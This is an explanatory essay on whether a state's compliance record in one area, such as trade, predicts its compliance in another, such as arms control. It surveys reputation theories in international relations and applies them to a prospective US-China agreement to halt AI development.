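# Does a state's compliance record in one issue area predict its compliance in another?

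## What would it mean for a compliance record to predict anything?

A state's compliance record is the history of the agreements it has kept and broken, set against the chances it had to break them. Governments use these records to decide whether to trust another state with a new agreement, which often covers a different issue from the old ones. For example, a diplomat may judge a state's promise about missiles by whether it kept a promise about tariffs. Political scientists and international lawyers disagree about whether that inference is sound.

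The disagreement now bears on artificial intelligence (AI). An AI halt agreement, meaning an international agreement to stop or limit development of the most capable AI systems, would need both the United States and China. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). People who doubt that a binding agreement could follow tend to point to the other side's past. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China has long taken the benefits of trade agreements while evading the obligations, and that Beijing "intends to cheat" on AI arms control. Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, points to a territorial dispute. In 2016 a tribunal in The Hague rejected China's sweeping claims in the South China Sea, and China's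 foreign ministry called the ruling a scrap of paper. Browne therefore finds it hard to take at face value China's offer of AI as a public good for the world.

Yu (2025) makes the same kind of argument against the United States in *America's fickle commitments*, published on the website of the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The article lists American "withdrawals and breaches" and concludes that the United States is unreliable even to its allies. A government that hears such claims about a prospective partner has to decide whether to trust the partner's new promise less, and by how much.

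### Promises, breaches and reputations

A commitment is anything a state has promised in a treaty or other agreement. Compliance is conduct that matches the promise, and a breach is conduct that violates it while it is still in force. A state that leaves an agreement in a way its terms allow has not breached it, just as a tenant who gives notice and moves out has not broken the lease.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* includes an example of open exit and one of secret breach. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleship tonnage, and then built beyond the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history while it remained a member. The paper treats both as warnings against signing an AI treaty, which is reasonable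 from the viewpoint of a partner that has held back in the meantime. But only Japan's partners had warning. The next partner can learn something from an open exit about how long a promise may last, whereas it learns from a secret breach that the promise may not hold even on the day of signing.

Yu's list mixes these categories. The American exits from UNESCO and the Paris climate agreement are withdrawals that those agreements permit. The closure of the US Agency for International Development ended a domestic agency, and the sanctions on the International Criminal Court target a body that the United States never joined. The item closest to a breach is a White House budget that would cut UN funding by 87 percent, including legally required dues, but it was still a proposal when Yu wrote. Much of this may be bad policy, but it is weak evidence about whether the United States keeps promises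 while they bind it. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, distinguishes a reputation for keeping obligations from a reputation as a good global citizen. A state that honours every agreement it signs can still look like a poor global citizen if it refuses to sign others.

Sometimes the parties disagree about who broke an agreement. In its April 2025 white paper on trade with the United States (reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025), China claims that it scrupulously honoured the two countries' "Phase One" trade deal and that the United States failed to. Anyone who compiles a compliance record has to decide disputes like this one, and those decisions become part of the data.

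Reliability, reputation and resolve are also distinct. Reliability is the actual probability that a state will keep a given commitment. Reputation is what others believe about its future conduct because of its past conduct. A state's reputation can stay bad after its reliability improves, as a restaurant's can after a good chef takes over. Resolve is a state's willingness to risk war to get its way. A state that refuses to back down in disputes may still keep its agreements.

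Much of the scholarship on reputation in international politics is about resolve, and writers often use "reputation" to mean only a reputation for resolve. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, advise specifying what a state has a reputation for and with whom. This helps with Browne's example, in which onlookers learn about China's resolve when its coast guard turns water cannon on Philippine boats. China's refusal to accept a ruling under a convention it had joined bears on its reliability.

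A compliance record's predictive value also depends on whose record it is. Treaties bind states, but governments decide whether to keep them, and governments change. Brewster gives the example of the detention of terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay, which many commentators considered a breach of the Geneva Conventions. Observers who blamed the Bush administration could form a new judgment under the next president. Those who blamed the voters would want to see several elections go the other way before changing their view, and those who blamed the wide discretion that the American constitution gives any president in wartime would have little reason to change theirs. The same breach can therefore affect a forecast made four years later a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what the observer thinks caused it.

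### Conduct, belief and sound inference

An issue area is a field of agreement with its own stakes and officials, such as trade, arms control or the environment. In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) use a household example to illustrate the problem of using behavior in one area to predict behavior in another. You plan to pay a teenager to look after your house and pets for two months. He then makes a mess of your website after calling himself an expert programmer, and you have to decide whether to still hire him to look after the house.

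People who argue about the international version often confuse three questions: whether states behave consistently across issue areas, whether observers believe they do, and whether observers should believe it, given what else they know.

A state's compliance on trade helps predict its compliance on arms only if states that break trade agreements break arms agreements more often than other states do. Suppose that 100 states each sign a trade agreement and an arms agreement, and that 40 of them break the trade agreement. If 10 of those 40 also break the arms agreement, and 15 of the other 60 do, the rate of breach on arms is 25 percent in both groups. A state's trade record would then predict nothing about arms, even though a critic could name ten states that broke both agreements.

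Whether observers expect a state's conduct to carry over from one issue area to another is a separate question from whether it does. In May 2026 Semafor quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal, who doubted that China was "a trustworthy partner" for talks on AI and thought the talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. His remark is good evidence that at least one senator extends distrust from one subject to another, but it is not evidence about what China would do under an AI agreement. Observers could also make the opposite error, if conduct does carry over between areas and they fail to notice.

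Whether observers *should* infer a state's compliance in one area from its record in another depends on what else they know about the state, as well as on how often the two match. A real but weak correlation between compliance on trade and on arms might be useful when nothing else is known, but it might add little for a government that already has good intelligence on what the other side stands to gain from the new agreement and good ways to verify compliance.

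Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. A first-order belief is what I think of you, and a second-order belief is what I think you think of me. The two can differ. Dafoe and colleagues describe two observers who both consider a state weak, while each thinks the other considers it strong.

Such a mismatch can change how states behave. Suppose officials in Beijing never think about tariffs when they weigh an American promise on AI. If officials in Washington believe that they do, Washington still has a reason to keep its tariff promises. It loses that reason if it believes Beijing ignores tariffs, even if Beijing actually considers them. A state's concern for its reputation therefore depends on what it thinks its partner believes (a second-order belief), while the partner's decision to sign depends on what the partner itself believes (a first-order belief). Evidence about one can't simply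 stand in for evidence about the other. According to *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, discussions of reputation focus almost exclusively on first-order beliefs. That work concerns resolve, where the two kinds of belief can reinforce each other. If I come to think you are more resolved, I may become less resolved, and you may become more so when you notice.

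### From a list of breaches to a record

A list of a state's breaches doesn't show how reliably it complies unless we also know how many occasions it had to break its word. A state with three breaches may have a terrible record or an excellent one, depending on whether it had four such occasions or four thousand.

Research on military alliances shows how much a compliance rate can depend on what counts as compliance. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reviews the successive estimates. These studies count "alliance performance opportunities", occasions on which war puts an alliance to the test. Two studies from the 1980s found that states honoured their alliances on only 27 and 23 percent of such occasions. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, went back to the treaty texts. Many pacts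 apply only against a particular enemy or in a particular region, and some do not oblige anyone to fight. When they measured conduct against what each treaty required, the figure rose to 74.5 percent for the years from 1816 to 1945. Storm reports that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann later used the same approach on a period running to 2003 and got 50 percent, or 41 percent for defence pacts alone.

Whether a single case counts as a breach can likewise depend on which agreement the compiler reads. When India attacked Pakistan in 1971, the United States did not go to war for its ally. The United States and Pakistan both belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, but the American obligation under that treaty covered only communist aggression, so the United States did not break it by staying out. Storm adds in a footnote that a separate agreement of 1959 did commit the United States to Pakistan's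 defence.

Storm reports that in the data behind the 50 percent figure, the United States has not fulfilled a single alliance commitment since the Second World War, yet most of its alliances have lasted. Storm attributes this to the data, which include only alliances affected by an interstate war. A pact so credible that nobody attacks never enters the data, so the count leaves out most of the occasions when an alliance worked. The coding also requires a state to join the war, so military help short of fighting counts as a failure.

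Counting every year of every treaty would err in the opposite direction. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, imagines Iceland and Lesotho signing a pact not to invade each other. Both would comply perfectly, but nobody would learn anything from it, because neither was ever tempted to invade. The occasions worth counting are those when a state would have gained from a breach. These are much harder to identify than the years a treaty was in force, because someone has to judge what the state stood to gain, and analysts will differ. That judgement seems unavoidable, since leaving it out amounts to assuming that states were equally tempted to breach every treaty at all times.

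Why a state broke its word also matters, because it may have been unable to comply rather than unwilling. In Guzman's example, a civil war makes part of a country too dangerous for environmental officials, and the state falls short of an environmental treaty. Everyone expected this, so nobody has reason to trust the state's word less. Inability can still matter to a forecast. A government that could not make its factories obey a pollution treaty may also struggle to make its AI companies obey a halt, however sincerely it signed. Help with enforcement would improve such a government's compliance more than the threat of punishment would.

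Last, a record needs to be compared with what other states did in the same position. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), summarises research that attributes alliance reliability to a state's strategic surroundings and its opportunities to renege, and little of it to democracy. If that is right, a state may have a clean record because its surroundings gave it little reason to break its commitments. Browne's article begins such a comparison. Paul Reichler, the lawyer who argued the Philippines' case in The Hague, told Browne that China, the United States, Israel and Russia are all acting with impunity. If most powerful states would have rejected a ruling like the one of 2016, China's rejection is evidence of how powerful states behave under that kind of temptation, and much weaker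 evidence that China is especially inclined to break promises. A government that distrusted Beijing because of it would then have to extend some of the same distrust to Washington.

By these standards, the charge based on China's trade record is incomplete. Dodge and Hochberg call China's conduct a "consistent history" but cite only one concrete example, an article on the decline of the American telecoms manufacturer Lucent. They do not count the trade obligations that China kept to its own disadvantage, or ask how other large economies behaved under similar pressure. They could still be right, but one example is not enough to show it.

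Scholars would disagree about how to use even a well-made compliance record. Some think a state has one general reputation for keeping promises, so a breach in any area damages its credibility in all of them. Others, including Downs and Jones, think reputations are issue-specific, so a state can be trustworthy on trade and untrustworthy on the environment. Guzman is willing to accept this view too. The political scientist Daryl Press defends the current-interests view, which holds that credibility depends on a state's present power and stakes, and that its past conduct adds little. Jonathan Mercer's doubts about reputation lend this view some support. Dodge and Hochberg draw on more than one of these positions. Besides citing China's trade record, they argue that China is behind in AI and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. This second argument rests on present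 interests, so it would be just as strong if China had never broken a trade agreement.

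## Does a state have one reputation or several?

Governments often keep agreements they would rather break. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane called this the puzzle of compliance and tried to solve it without assuming that governments are idealistic. His solution, which relies on reputation, is the usual starting point for the view that a state has one general reputation.

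In one of Keohane's examples, manufacturers of nuts and bolts press their government to impose import quotas, which would violate the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty of the time. If the government considers nuts and bolts alone, it may still gain from the quotas, and Keohane would call this a "myopic self-interest" in adopting them. But the government also wants other countries to open their markets to its semiconductors, and violating GATT would hurt that effort.

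Fear of retaliation may keep the government from breaking a rule. Keohane thought this fear too weak to explain much, because retaliation also hurts the country that carries it out, and each victim would rather leave it to the others. By the time he wrote, GATT's members had used its retaliation provisions only once, and ineffectively. The government may also worry that its breach will encourage other countries to break the rules. A selfish government would mostly ignore that harm because most of it would fall on others, but a bad reputation would hurt the government itself.

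Keohane compares international agreements to used cars. A buyer who can't tell whether a car is defective will offer less than a good one is worth, but a dealer known for honesty can charge more. A government signing an agreement likewise can't see whether the other side will keep it, so it puts less trust in a government with a bad record and offers it worse terms. A government that expects to need more agreements therefore has a selfish reason to keep an unwelcome one, unless it can break its word in secret.

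None of this requires a general reputation. Nuts, bolts and semiconductors are all matters of trade, so the example would work just as well if the government had a separate reputation for trade. Keohane also argues that governments belong to many international regimes, or sets of rules for particular subjects, and that breaching one is likely to affect the others. But here he is mostly describing retaliation, in which partners respond to a breach on one subject by hitting back on another. They can do that without believing that the violator has become less reliable on the second subject. Keohane gives governments a good reason to care about reputation, but he doesn't settle whether a reputation earned on one subject extends to others.

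Other writers assumed that a state's reputation extends to every issue area. Downs and Jones collect several examples, including a warning by the lawyer Richard Williamson that India would severely damage its reputation as a trustworthy country if it did not join the nuclear test ban it had campaigned for. India would have broken no agreement by staying out, so Williamson was applying the idea even where no promise had been broken.

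### Guzman's thresholds

Guzman later set out a simple model of how a reputation for compliance rises and falls. He first compares what a state would gain or lose by keeping a treaty or breaking it, apart from any effect on its reputation. If the state does better by complying on those terms, its compliance reveals nothing, as with the pact between Iceland and Lesotho.

A state that would gain by breaking a treaty will comply only if its reputation is worth more to it than that gain. A good reputation is valuable because other states make larger concessions in return for a promise they believe. Some states expect many more negotiations than others, so they benefit more from a good reputation and should be willing to give up more to protect it.

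In Guzman's model, a state's reputation is what observers believe about how much it will give up to comply, since they don't know the exact amount. They expect a state with a good reputation to comply if the sacrifice is no greater than some amount X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller amount, Y.

Suppose observers believe that one state will keep an agreement if the burden of complying is no more than 10, and that a second state will do so only if the burden is no more than 4. They expect both states to comply when the burden is 2 and both to breach when it is 15. Conduct that matches these expectations may make observers more confident in their beliefs, but it doesn't change them. When the burden is 7, observers expect the first state to comply and the second to breach. If the first state breaches, its reputation suffers because its threshold must be lower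 than they thought, and if the second complies, its reputation improves.

A breach therefore damages a state's reputation most when the state gains very little from it. A state that gains 3 by breaking a promise reveals more about itself than one that gains 15, even if the second breach does far more harm. The model assumes that observers know what each state stood to gain, which Guzman admits is a strong assumption. Observers who think a state gained 5 from a breach, when it really gained 12, will blame it for something that almost any state would have done.

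Guzman first presents the model with a single threshold for all of international law, so a state has the same threshold for tariffs as for missiles. The rest of the model would work in the same way if each state had one threshold for trade and another for arms control. Guzman leaves open whether a state's reputation divides by issue area, by government or by pairs of countries.

The economists Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe (1998), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, showed how much can depend on whether a state has one reputation or several. Lenders have few ways to force governments to repay their debts. The traditional explanation for why governments repay anyway was that they want to be able to borrow again. In 1989 Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff showed that this motive is not enough if a government can earn the market rate of return on savings abroad. At some point the government does better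 to default, save the money it would have repaid and draw on those savings in bad years. Lenders would foresee this and refuse to lend.

Cole and Kehoe pointed out that the argument assumes a "partial" reputation, in which a default damages trust only among lenders. They modeled a general reputation, in which a government that proves untrustworthy in one relationship seems untrustworthy in others too. A defaulting government can use savings abroad in place of a loan, but not in place of everything else that depends on trust. It therefore has much more to lose, and the model can support large amounts of debt.

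This result shows what governments would do if their partners generalised from one promise to another, but not whether partners do so or would be right to. Researchers have since examined the last question by testing whether governments that default also seize foreign investors' property.

### Why a state keeps some agreements and breaks others

Downs and Jones point out that the same state often has very different compliance rates under different agreements, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a general reputation. Partners who used only the state's average would be losing useful information.

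Downs and Jones found no detailed defence of the general view in the literature, so they tried to construct one. States might have something like a character, based perhaps on their leaders' ideology or their place in the world. But an honest person tends to be honest with everyone, so a state with an honest character should have fairly uniform compliance rates across issue areas. Alternatively, a state might deliberately cultivate a reputation as part of its grand strategy, which would allow it to be more careful in some areas than in others. Its partners would notice, though, and start to judge it area by area, so it would have several reputations whether it wanted them or not.

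Downs and Jones's own explanation is that the burden of compliance changes after a state signs an agreement. Keohane had noticed something similar. Members of the International Energy Agency, for example, promise to share oil in an emergency without knowing how much they will have to share. Downs and Jones take their list of what causes these changes from the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, who attributed most violations to ambiguous treaty language, limited capacity to comply, and social, economic or political changes that nobody had planned for.

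The effects of these causes vary from one agreement to another. A convention on trade in endangered species is far harder for the United States to enforce than for Switzerland, because the United States has much more territory and border traffic. Other treaties make similar demands on both countries. A mild recession might make it harder for a government to repay its loans but affect its compliance with a pesticide agreement quite differently.

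States could try to prevent such breaches with harsh penalties, such as ending a treaty forever after a single violation, which game theorists call the "grim strategy". Real treaties have nothing like this, and Downs and Jones think the reason is that members want some room to break the rules themselves. Many members of GATT preferred weak enforcement because they knew that unemployment would sometimes make tariffs politically hard to resist. They were better off with a treaty that tolerated occasional breaches, but penalized them, than with one that tolerated none. If that is right, a government that raises a tariff in a slump and accepts the usual penalty has done roughly what its partners expected. They can learn little from its conduct about how it would behave under an agreement that leaves no such room.

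The more a member values an agreement, the larger the rise in costs the agreement can survive. Downs and Jones argue that a breach should change observers' estimates only for agreements that face the same or similar sources of changing costs and that the violator values no more than the one it broke.

### A worked example

Suppose a state belongs to two agreements. Agreement A is worth 7 to it and agreement B is worth 9. A compliance cost shock, an unforeseen rise in the cost of keeping an agreement, then occurs, and its size is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The state breaks an agreement if the cost of keeping it exceeds the agreement's value, so it breaks A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.1.

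One lasting shock may hit both agreements, as a long recession might hit a trade agreement and a loan. If an observer then sees the state break A, the shock must be between 7 and 10. A third of that range lies above 9, so the probability that the state will break B rises from 0.1 to one third. If the observer sees the state break B first, the shock must be above 9, so the state is certain to break A too.

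Now suppose that A and B face independent shocks. A breach of A shows that A became much harder to comply with, but it isn't evidence that B did, so the probability that the state will break B is still 0.1. Likewise, a breach of B leaves the probability for A at 0.3. The same is true if A and B share a shock, but it passes and a new one replaces it before the state's next decision. A shared shock therefore has to last for one breach to help predict another, and a breach during a crisis 20 years ago may be of little use in predicting compliance today.

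A forecaster can learn from compliance as well as from breaches. If both agreements face the same shock and the state keeps A, the shock can't be above 7, so the state will certainly keep B. If it keeps B, the probability that it will break A falls from 0.3 to about 0.22.

The example supports what Downs and Jones say about shocks, but only partly supports what they say about value. On their account, a breach of A should not change the estimated risk of a breach of B, because the state values B more. In the example, a breach of A more than triples that risk. The inference is still stronger in the other direction, because a breach of B makes a breach of A certain.

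Their condition works better when the gap in value is large. If B were worth 9.99, a breach of A would still more than triple the risk to B, but only from 0.1 percent to about 0.3 percent, and a partner could reasonably ignore the increase. If the two agreements are close in value, a partner who ignored the breach would be making a mistake.

### Dues, bananas and Haiti

Downs and Jones support their theory with a few episodes. In one, the United States had paid its bills to NATO but was behind on its dues to the United Nations at the time they wrote. They say officials at each organisation knew how the United States treated the other, but planned according to how it treated their own. This is a good example of a state treating the same kind of obligation in two ways at once. It is less useful as evidence about inference, because both groups of officials had direct experience of American behaviour.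 It doesn't show what they would have predicted about an American promise in a third field, where they had none.

In the late 1990s the United States and its European allies acted together against Slobodan Milošević's Yugoslavia while they quarrelled over trade in bananas. Americans complained about European protectionism and a lack of commitment to multilateralism, but this had little effect on the war. Downs and Jones conclude that the trade dispute didn't damage anyone's reputation on security. Another explanation is that the allies all wanted to win the war, so they could cooperate without thinking much about reputation.

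The third episode took place in Haiti, where a small number of local security forces turned away American troops trying to land as part of a UN mission. An American policymaker called the embarrassment a blow to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones reply that he surely didn't urge his superiors to telephone Germany and confirm that the United States would still defend it, because they think the Germans knew that the United States valued the two commitments very differently. This is plausible, and it fits the case in which B is worth 9.99, but they cite no German official. The episode is also at least as much about resolve as about reliability, as is most of the work of Jonathan Mercer, whose book is their source for the policymaker's remark.

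They also found virtually no examples in the literature of a state that broke an agreement in one area and lost its reputation in every other area. That is a fair argument against the idea that every breach damages a state's reputation everywhere. It doesn't rule out a weaker spillover into one or two neighbouring areas, which could be common without producing such a case.

### Punishment without distrust

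States sometimes respond to a breach in one area by withdrawing cooperation in another, but this need not mean that they expect breaches there too. They may be trying to force the state to change its behaviour, which Downs and Jones call coercive linkage. The states that stopped trading with Iraq after it violated its weapons inspections agreement wanted to change its behaviour on weapons, and didn't expect it to cheat them on trade. Sanctions on South Africa similarly aimed to force it to end apartheid, although no treaty was at issue.

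Downs and Jones suggest a way to distinguish lost trust from coercion. A partner that has lost trust will reduce cooperation where another breach would hurt it most, whereas a partner that wants to coerce will reduce cooperation where doing so hurts the violator most. The United States sometimes threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) because of China's human rights record. It didn't threaten at the same time to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements, and most other states made no threats at all. The United States seems to have been using trade to put pressure on China. If it had concluded from China's human rights record that China couldn't be trusted to keep any agreement, it should have been at least as worried about arms control.

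The difference may not matter much to a government deciding whether to break a promise. Lost exports hurt just as much whether the other side acts out of distrust or strategy, so Keohane's network of linked agreements can still encourage compliance. But the difference matters a great deal for predicting what a state will do. Trade sanctions imposed over a human rights breach are not evidence that states that violate human rights agreements are worse at keeping trade agreements.

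### When a reputation is more general

Downs and Jones make an exception for new states, and for new regimes that break sharply with the past. In their example, a teenager fails to build you a website. If he has just moved into the neighbourhood, you may well decide that he is untrustworthy and find someone else to look after your house. If he has worked reliably for you for years, you will probably conclude only that he is bad at programming. A new state's partners likewise have little else to go on.

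Partners tend to test new states with agreements of modest importance before risking anything larger, so new states have a strong reason to comply in every area at first. Separate reputations then develop as evidence accumulates. This happens quickly in trade and human rights, where states have frequent occasions to comply or not. It takes longer in security, because years can pass before anything tests an alliance. Downs and Jones think this may be one reason security specialists talk so much about reputation.

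The United States and China are established states with long records in many areas. But an AI halt agreement would be a new kind of agreement for both, so neither has a record of keeping or breaking one. Downs and Jones don't discuss new subjects, but their reasoning suggests that a partner should look for older agreements that faced similar pressures and mattered about as much to the other side, and give less weight to the rest.

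Downs and Jones also suggest that some issue areas are more "central" than others. Recessions make it harder to comply with trade agreements and many others, and a major security shock can disrupt both trade and human rights agreements. Breaches in trade and security should therefore have wider implications for a state's reputation than breaches of environmental or human rights agreements. They admit that little is known about how closely the difficulty of complying in one area is correlated with the difficulty in others, and this part of the theory is more conjecture than finding.

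It is also hard to reconcile with their own evidence. They call trade and security the two central areas, but they cite the bananas and Yugoslavia episode as evidence that a trade dispute had no effect on security. The two claims are compatible only if the cause of a breach matters more than the area where it occurs. A government that breaks a trade agreement because of a deep recession may soon have trouble with its debts as well, while one that does so to favour a particular group of banana growers probably won't.

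What other states can learn from a breach also depends on how important the victim is to the state that committed it. When a state can break an agreement with one partner but keep it with others, as with trade agreements and alliances, it will tend to treat its most valuable partners best. A small country should therefore worry more than a large one when a great power breaks a promise to another small country, since the great power may value the two small countries about equally. By this reasoning, Vietnam can learn more than the United States can from how China treats the Philippines.

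Downs and Jones (2004), in *Reputation, compliance and development*, note that developing states generally have worse compliance records than developed ones, and that their records may deteriorate further if multilateral agreements multiply faster than their economies improve. If partners took those records to mean that a state was unreliable in general, a country that lacked the money to enforce one treaty could lose the chance to join other treaties that it could easily have complied with.

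### Ripples on a lake

The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner used Downs and Jones's argument to cast doubt on reputation as a force in international law. Guzman replied that their conclusion doesn't follow. The United States, for example, might care a great deal about its reputation on trade, because it hopes to sign more trade agreements, and much less about its reputation on the environment. If the two reputations are separate, its trade reputation depends only on what it does in trade, so each trade decision affects it more.

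Suppose a state has had 200 occasions to keep or break a commitment, 20 of them in trade. One more breach in trade lowers its overall compliance rate by about half a percentage point, but lowers its compliance rate in trade by about five points. Issue-specific reputations can therefore give a state a stronger reason to comply in the areas it values, and a weaker reason elsewhere.

In his reply, Guzman defends the power of reputation within an issue area by supposing that the areas are separate, so his argument doesn't help predict a state's conduct on arms from its trade record. Downs and Jones would accept much of his argument, since they also say that reputation matters, only less than many scholars think.

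Guzman, however, didn't believe that the separation was complete. In his 2008 book *How International Law Works*, he compared the effect of a breach to ripples on a lake, which are largest at the point of impact and shrink with distance. According to Brewster, he reasoned that a state that breaks one obligation probably cares less about the future than others had thought, which would affect its conduct on many issues. The foreword to a *Symposium on Andrew Guzman's How International Law Works* called his account of reputation the most novel and controversial part of the argument.

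In the example of agreements A and B, a breach of A could make observers think a breach of B more likely, even if the two agreements face independent shocks. Suppose observers think there is a one in five chance that the government is impatient, meaning that it cares only half as much about future benefits as it appears to, so that A is worth 3.5 to it and B is worth 4.5. Before any breach, they would estimate a 19 percent chance that the state will break B. An impatient government is more than twice as likely to break A as a patient one. If the state breaks A, observers' estimate of the chance that its government is impatient therefore rises from 20 to about 35 percent, and their estimate of the chance that it will break B rises to about 26 percent.

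Brewster objects that a breach can also be a sign that a state is more likely to keep other agreements. Suppose a Green Party wins an election. The new government may be less likely to keep a trade agreement that restricts environmental regulation, and more likely to keep environmental treaties. Treaties are policies as well as legal promises, so a government that breaks one may have changed its goals without losing respect for law in general.

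A small change to the example gives Brewster's result. Suppose A is a trade agreement, B is an environmental agreement, and the one in five possibility is now a government with green priorities that values A at 3.5 and B at 10. That government would never break B. If the state breaks A, the chance that it has such a government rises to about 35 percent, as before, but the probability that it will break B now falls from 8 percent to about 6.5 percent.

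So an observer who knows only that a state broke A can't be sure whether to raise or lower an estimate of its compliance with B, because impatience and new priorities could each explain the breach and have opposite implications for B. Guzman's image may still be right on average, if governments break agreements out of impatience more often than because their goals have changed. Neither Guzman nor Brewster shows which is more common.

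Guzman's thresholds are based on treating the state as a single, long-lived decision-maker. Brewster points out that decisions are made by governments, and a government with only two years left in office may care little about harm to its successors. A dictator facing a domestic revolt may have an even shorter horizon. How much a state will sacrifice to protect its reputation can therefore change even while the same government is in power, and a compliance record built under one set of political pressures may be a poor guide to behavior under another.

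How far reputations carry over between issue areas matters especially for agreements that need every state to take part. Brewster argues that if a state misses its emissions targets under a climate treaty, the other members gain nothing by shutting it out of future climate treaties, because its pollution would still affect them. She says the same of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In such agreements, reputation can deter a breach only if the violator loses opportunities in another area. An AI halt agreement would have this problem too, since a state that other members excluded for cheating could build whatever it liked.

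Finally, Brewster doubts that Guzman's theory could be proved wrong. In 2002 the Bush administration raised tariffs on steel in violation of WTO law. One could argue that this showed a disregard for international agreements in general and would damage American credibility on trade, security and human rights for years, or that it affected only the Bush administration's reputation, and only for trade in politically sensitive goods such as steel, textiles and farm products. Guzman's theory is consistent with both conclusions. In *Unpacking the State's Reputation*, Brewster (2009) describes reputation used this way as an error term, which absorbs whatever the rest of a theory can't explain.

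Downs and Jones are less open to this criticism, because their conditions imply that some breaches should have no effect on some agreements. If the steel tariffs were a response to pressure from a struggling industry, observers should expect trouble over textiles before they expect trouble in NATO. That prediction, made in 2002, could have turned out to be wrong. But nobody can directly observe how much a state values an agreement or which shocks will affect it, and Downs and Jones concede that governments may not be able to draw such fine distinctions. Someone who decides only afterwards that two agreements faced "similar" shocks can also make the theory fit almost any outcome.

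## Do present interests predict better than past conduct?

Guzman's model and Downs and Jones's theory both assume that governments look at a state's past conduct when deciding whether to believe it. On the current-interests view, they look mostly at the state's present power and stakes. Jennifer Lind of Dartmouth asked whether Chinese leaders would reason that President Obama wouldn't defend Japan because he hadn't bombed Syria, or that the US Seventh Fleet could sink their navy and the United States had a strong interest in helping Japan. She thought the research overwhelmingly supported the second answer.

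Much of that research comes from Press, Mercer and another political scientist, Ted Hopf. All three studied resolve, and mainly asked whether governments believed one another's threats. None set out to explain why states keep or break treaties.

### What leaders said about their opponents

During the Cold War, the United States intervened in poor countries partly to convince the Soviet Union that it would defend more important places too. The reasoning was that if it abandoned South Vietnam, Moscow would doubt its promise to defend West Germany. In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), Hopf tested this reasoning by examining what Soviet leaders and foreign policy experts, in their public speeches and articles, concluded from Soviet gains in places such as Vietnam, Angola and Nicaragua, and from losses in places such as Ghana and Grenada. He looked for claims that American conduct in one of these places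 showed what the United States would do elsewhere. He found that Soviet leaders drew no such conclusions about Europe or East Asia.

Soviet leaders had reasons to sound confident whatever they thought, so their public statements are an imperfect guide to their private beliefs. Hopf also attributes part of the result to Leonid Brezhnev's rigid beliefs, which made it hard for him to respond to new information. If he is right, a more open-minded leader might have learned something from American conduct that Brezhnev missed.

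Mercer argued in *Reputation and international politics* (1996) that a state's conduct gives it a reputation only if observers explain the conduct by the state's character rather than its situation, and then use that explanation to predict what the state will do in a different situation. For example, if Germany thinks Russia backed down because its army was still weak after a war with Japan, Germany has learned nothing about Russia's resolve and should expect tougher behaviour once the army recovers.

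Mercer took from social psychology the idea that people tend to attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they like to circumstances. Governments want their adversaries to back down, so they attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances and its firmness to character. A state can therefore earn a reputation for resolve among its adversaries, but rarely one for weakness. The pattern reverses among allies, who welcome a state's firmness and dislike its weakness.

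Mercer used the diplomatic records of the powers involved to compare this theory with deterrence theory in three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia-Herzegovina. He counted a reputation only where leaders attributed an opponent's conduct to its character and used that judgment to predict what the opponent would do next. He found that leaders worried a great deal about their own reputations but that "their worries were often mistaken."

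Mercer later found the same mistake in the Korean War. *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013) quotes his account of Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who was certain in 1950 that his country's credibility was at stake. According to another passage from Mercer, in The American Conservative's *The Cult of "Credibility"*, the French were worried, but they feared that American resolve would lead to a major war over unimportant territory.

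For his thesis, *What causes credibility?* (2001), Press read private American and British government records on the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. He looked for evidence of whether officials judged Soviet threats by past Soviet conduct or by the current balance of power and interests. The period suits the test because the Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down. If past conduct mattered, officials should have taken each new threat less seriously. Press found that they took Soviet threats more seriously as the years passed. Yet the same officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations.

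Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, reports a similar result for Germany in the 1930s. German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. The best-known evidence against this is Hitler's remark in 1939, "Our enemies are worms. I saw them in Munich." The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'* gives Press's answer that Hitler and his generals based much of their reasoning on assessments of the military balance. Hitler was also trying to persuade his commanders to go to war at the time, so he had a reason to belittle the enemy whatever he believed.

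Press's evidence is stronger than Hopf's and Mercer's. Hopf and Mercer mostly report that leaders failed to draw certain conclusions, while Press reports that estimates of Soviet credibility rose when past conduct suggested they should fall. Even so, the growth of Soviet power in those years could have outweighed a real loss of reputation. To rule that out, we would need to know how credible Soviet threats would have become if the Soviet Union had never bluffed.

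Harvey and Mitton (2016), in *Fighting for Credibility*, object that all three authors tested too crude a theory. Press set out to refute the claim that leaders judge credibility by an enemy's history of keeping commitments, and Mercer tested the claim that conduct in the last crisis should govern expectations in the next. Harvey and Mitton know of no prominent deterrence theorist who thinks that only past conduct matters. Leaders can focus mainly on power and interests and still give some weight to the past, so refuting the extreme theory does not refute a moderate one. But the extreme theory had defenders in government. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, cite a 1965 Defense Department memo that attributed 70 percent of the justification for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation.

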